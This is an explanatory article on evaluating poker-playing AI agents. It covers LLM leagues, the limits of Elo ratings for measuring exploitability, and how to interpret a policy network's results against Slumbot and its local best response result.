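PokerSkill's code is public, so an opponent can calculate when its budgets run out. Suppose that after two large bets, 70% of the hands it might hold have no budget left for another call. A pot-sized bluff on the river would then win the pot 70% of the time and lose the same amount 30% of the time, for an average gain of 0.4 pots. GTO Wizard AI doesn't look for patterns like this. The version of PokerSkill without a language model would be easy to test with LBR, because it needs no search and always acts the same way in the same situation, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

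Other recent evaluations have language models play each other, and the results depend heavily on which models take part. In *Game Arena* (2026), Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the most one-sided result of any pair. But it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so its high average winnings came from large margins in a few pairings. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a winning record against every opponent. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 had done about as badly as a player who always folds.

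*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) rates 28 language models at heads-up no-limit hold'em, including more recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra. It uses Elo ratings, which summarise each player's results against the others in a single number. These ratings can't show whether a strategy is safe or exploitable. In a rock-paper-scissors league with one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper, one who always plays scissors and one who chooses at random, all four should end up with the same rating. Each of the first three beats one rival, loses to another and breaks even with the random player, who breaks even with everyone. Yet the first three are as exploitable as possible, while the random player can't be exploited at all.

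### A policy network level with Slumbot

Kubíček and colleagues tested the neural network they described in September 2026 with both a long match and LBR, which is rare for a no-limit agent. They trained it through self-play for four days on a single graphics processor. It keeps every hand separate, doesn't search during play, and learns which bet sizes to use. Over 900,000 hands against the latest version of Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h, so the two were about level.

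Its training also shows that match results can be misleading. In early runs, later versions of the network kept getting better against earlier versions but much worse against Slumbot. The network had stopped making some bets in self-play, and its responses to those bets got worse. This hurt its results against Slumbot but not against its earlier versions. The researchers fixed the problem partly by making the network choose a random type of action 1% of the time during training. In the final run, later versions still improved against earlier ones but improved little further against Slumbot.

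The LBR result is harder to interpret. Kubíček and colleagues give the final network's "local best response value" as −1,622.7 ± 158.9 but don't state whether LBR or the network lost. The account of LBR above treats this as a loss for LBR.

The researchers describe local best response (LBR) as a lower bound on exploitability, so its value is probably the amount that LBR wins. In another game, they report negative exploitability estimates and explain that their best response was only approximate.

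Other details suggest that the network lost to LBR. The LBR and Slumbot results share a plot, captioned as head-to-head performance against different methods, and the Slumbot result is given from the network's side, so the LBR result probably is too. The size of the LBR result also fits a loss for the network better. LBR had to call before the turn, and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. With the same options, it lost 881 mbb/h to ReBeL, a much more elaborate agent that searches during play. It would be surprising if LBR lost nearly twice as much to a network without search. A win of about 1,600 mbb/h for LBR would be close to the 1,388 it won from the rebuilt version of Slumbot.

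If LBR lost, the result gives no lower bound above zero, but if the network lost, its exploitability is at least about 1,460 mbb/h, nearly twice that of always folding. The network would be that exploitable even though it roughly broke even against Slumbot over 900,000 hands. Until someone establishes which side lost, the figure isn't evidence for either conclusion.

Running the researchers' code on a player who always calls would be enough to show whether the network's negative value means that LBR lost. With the same options, LBR is known to win about 49 big blinds a hand from that player. If the code gives a positive value for that player, then LBR lost to the network.
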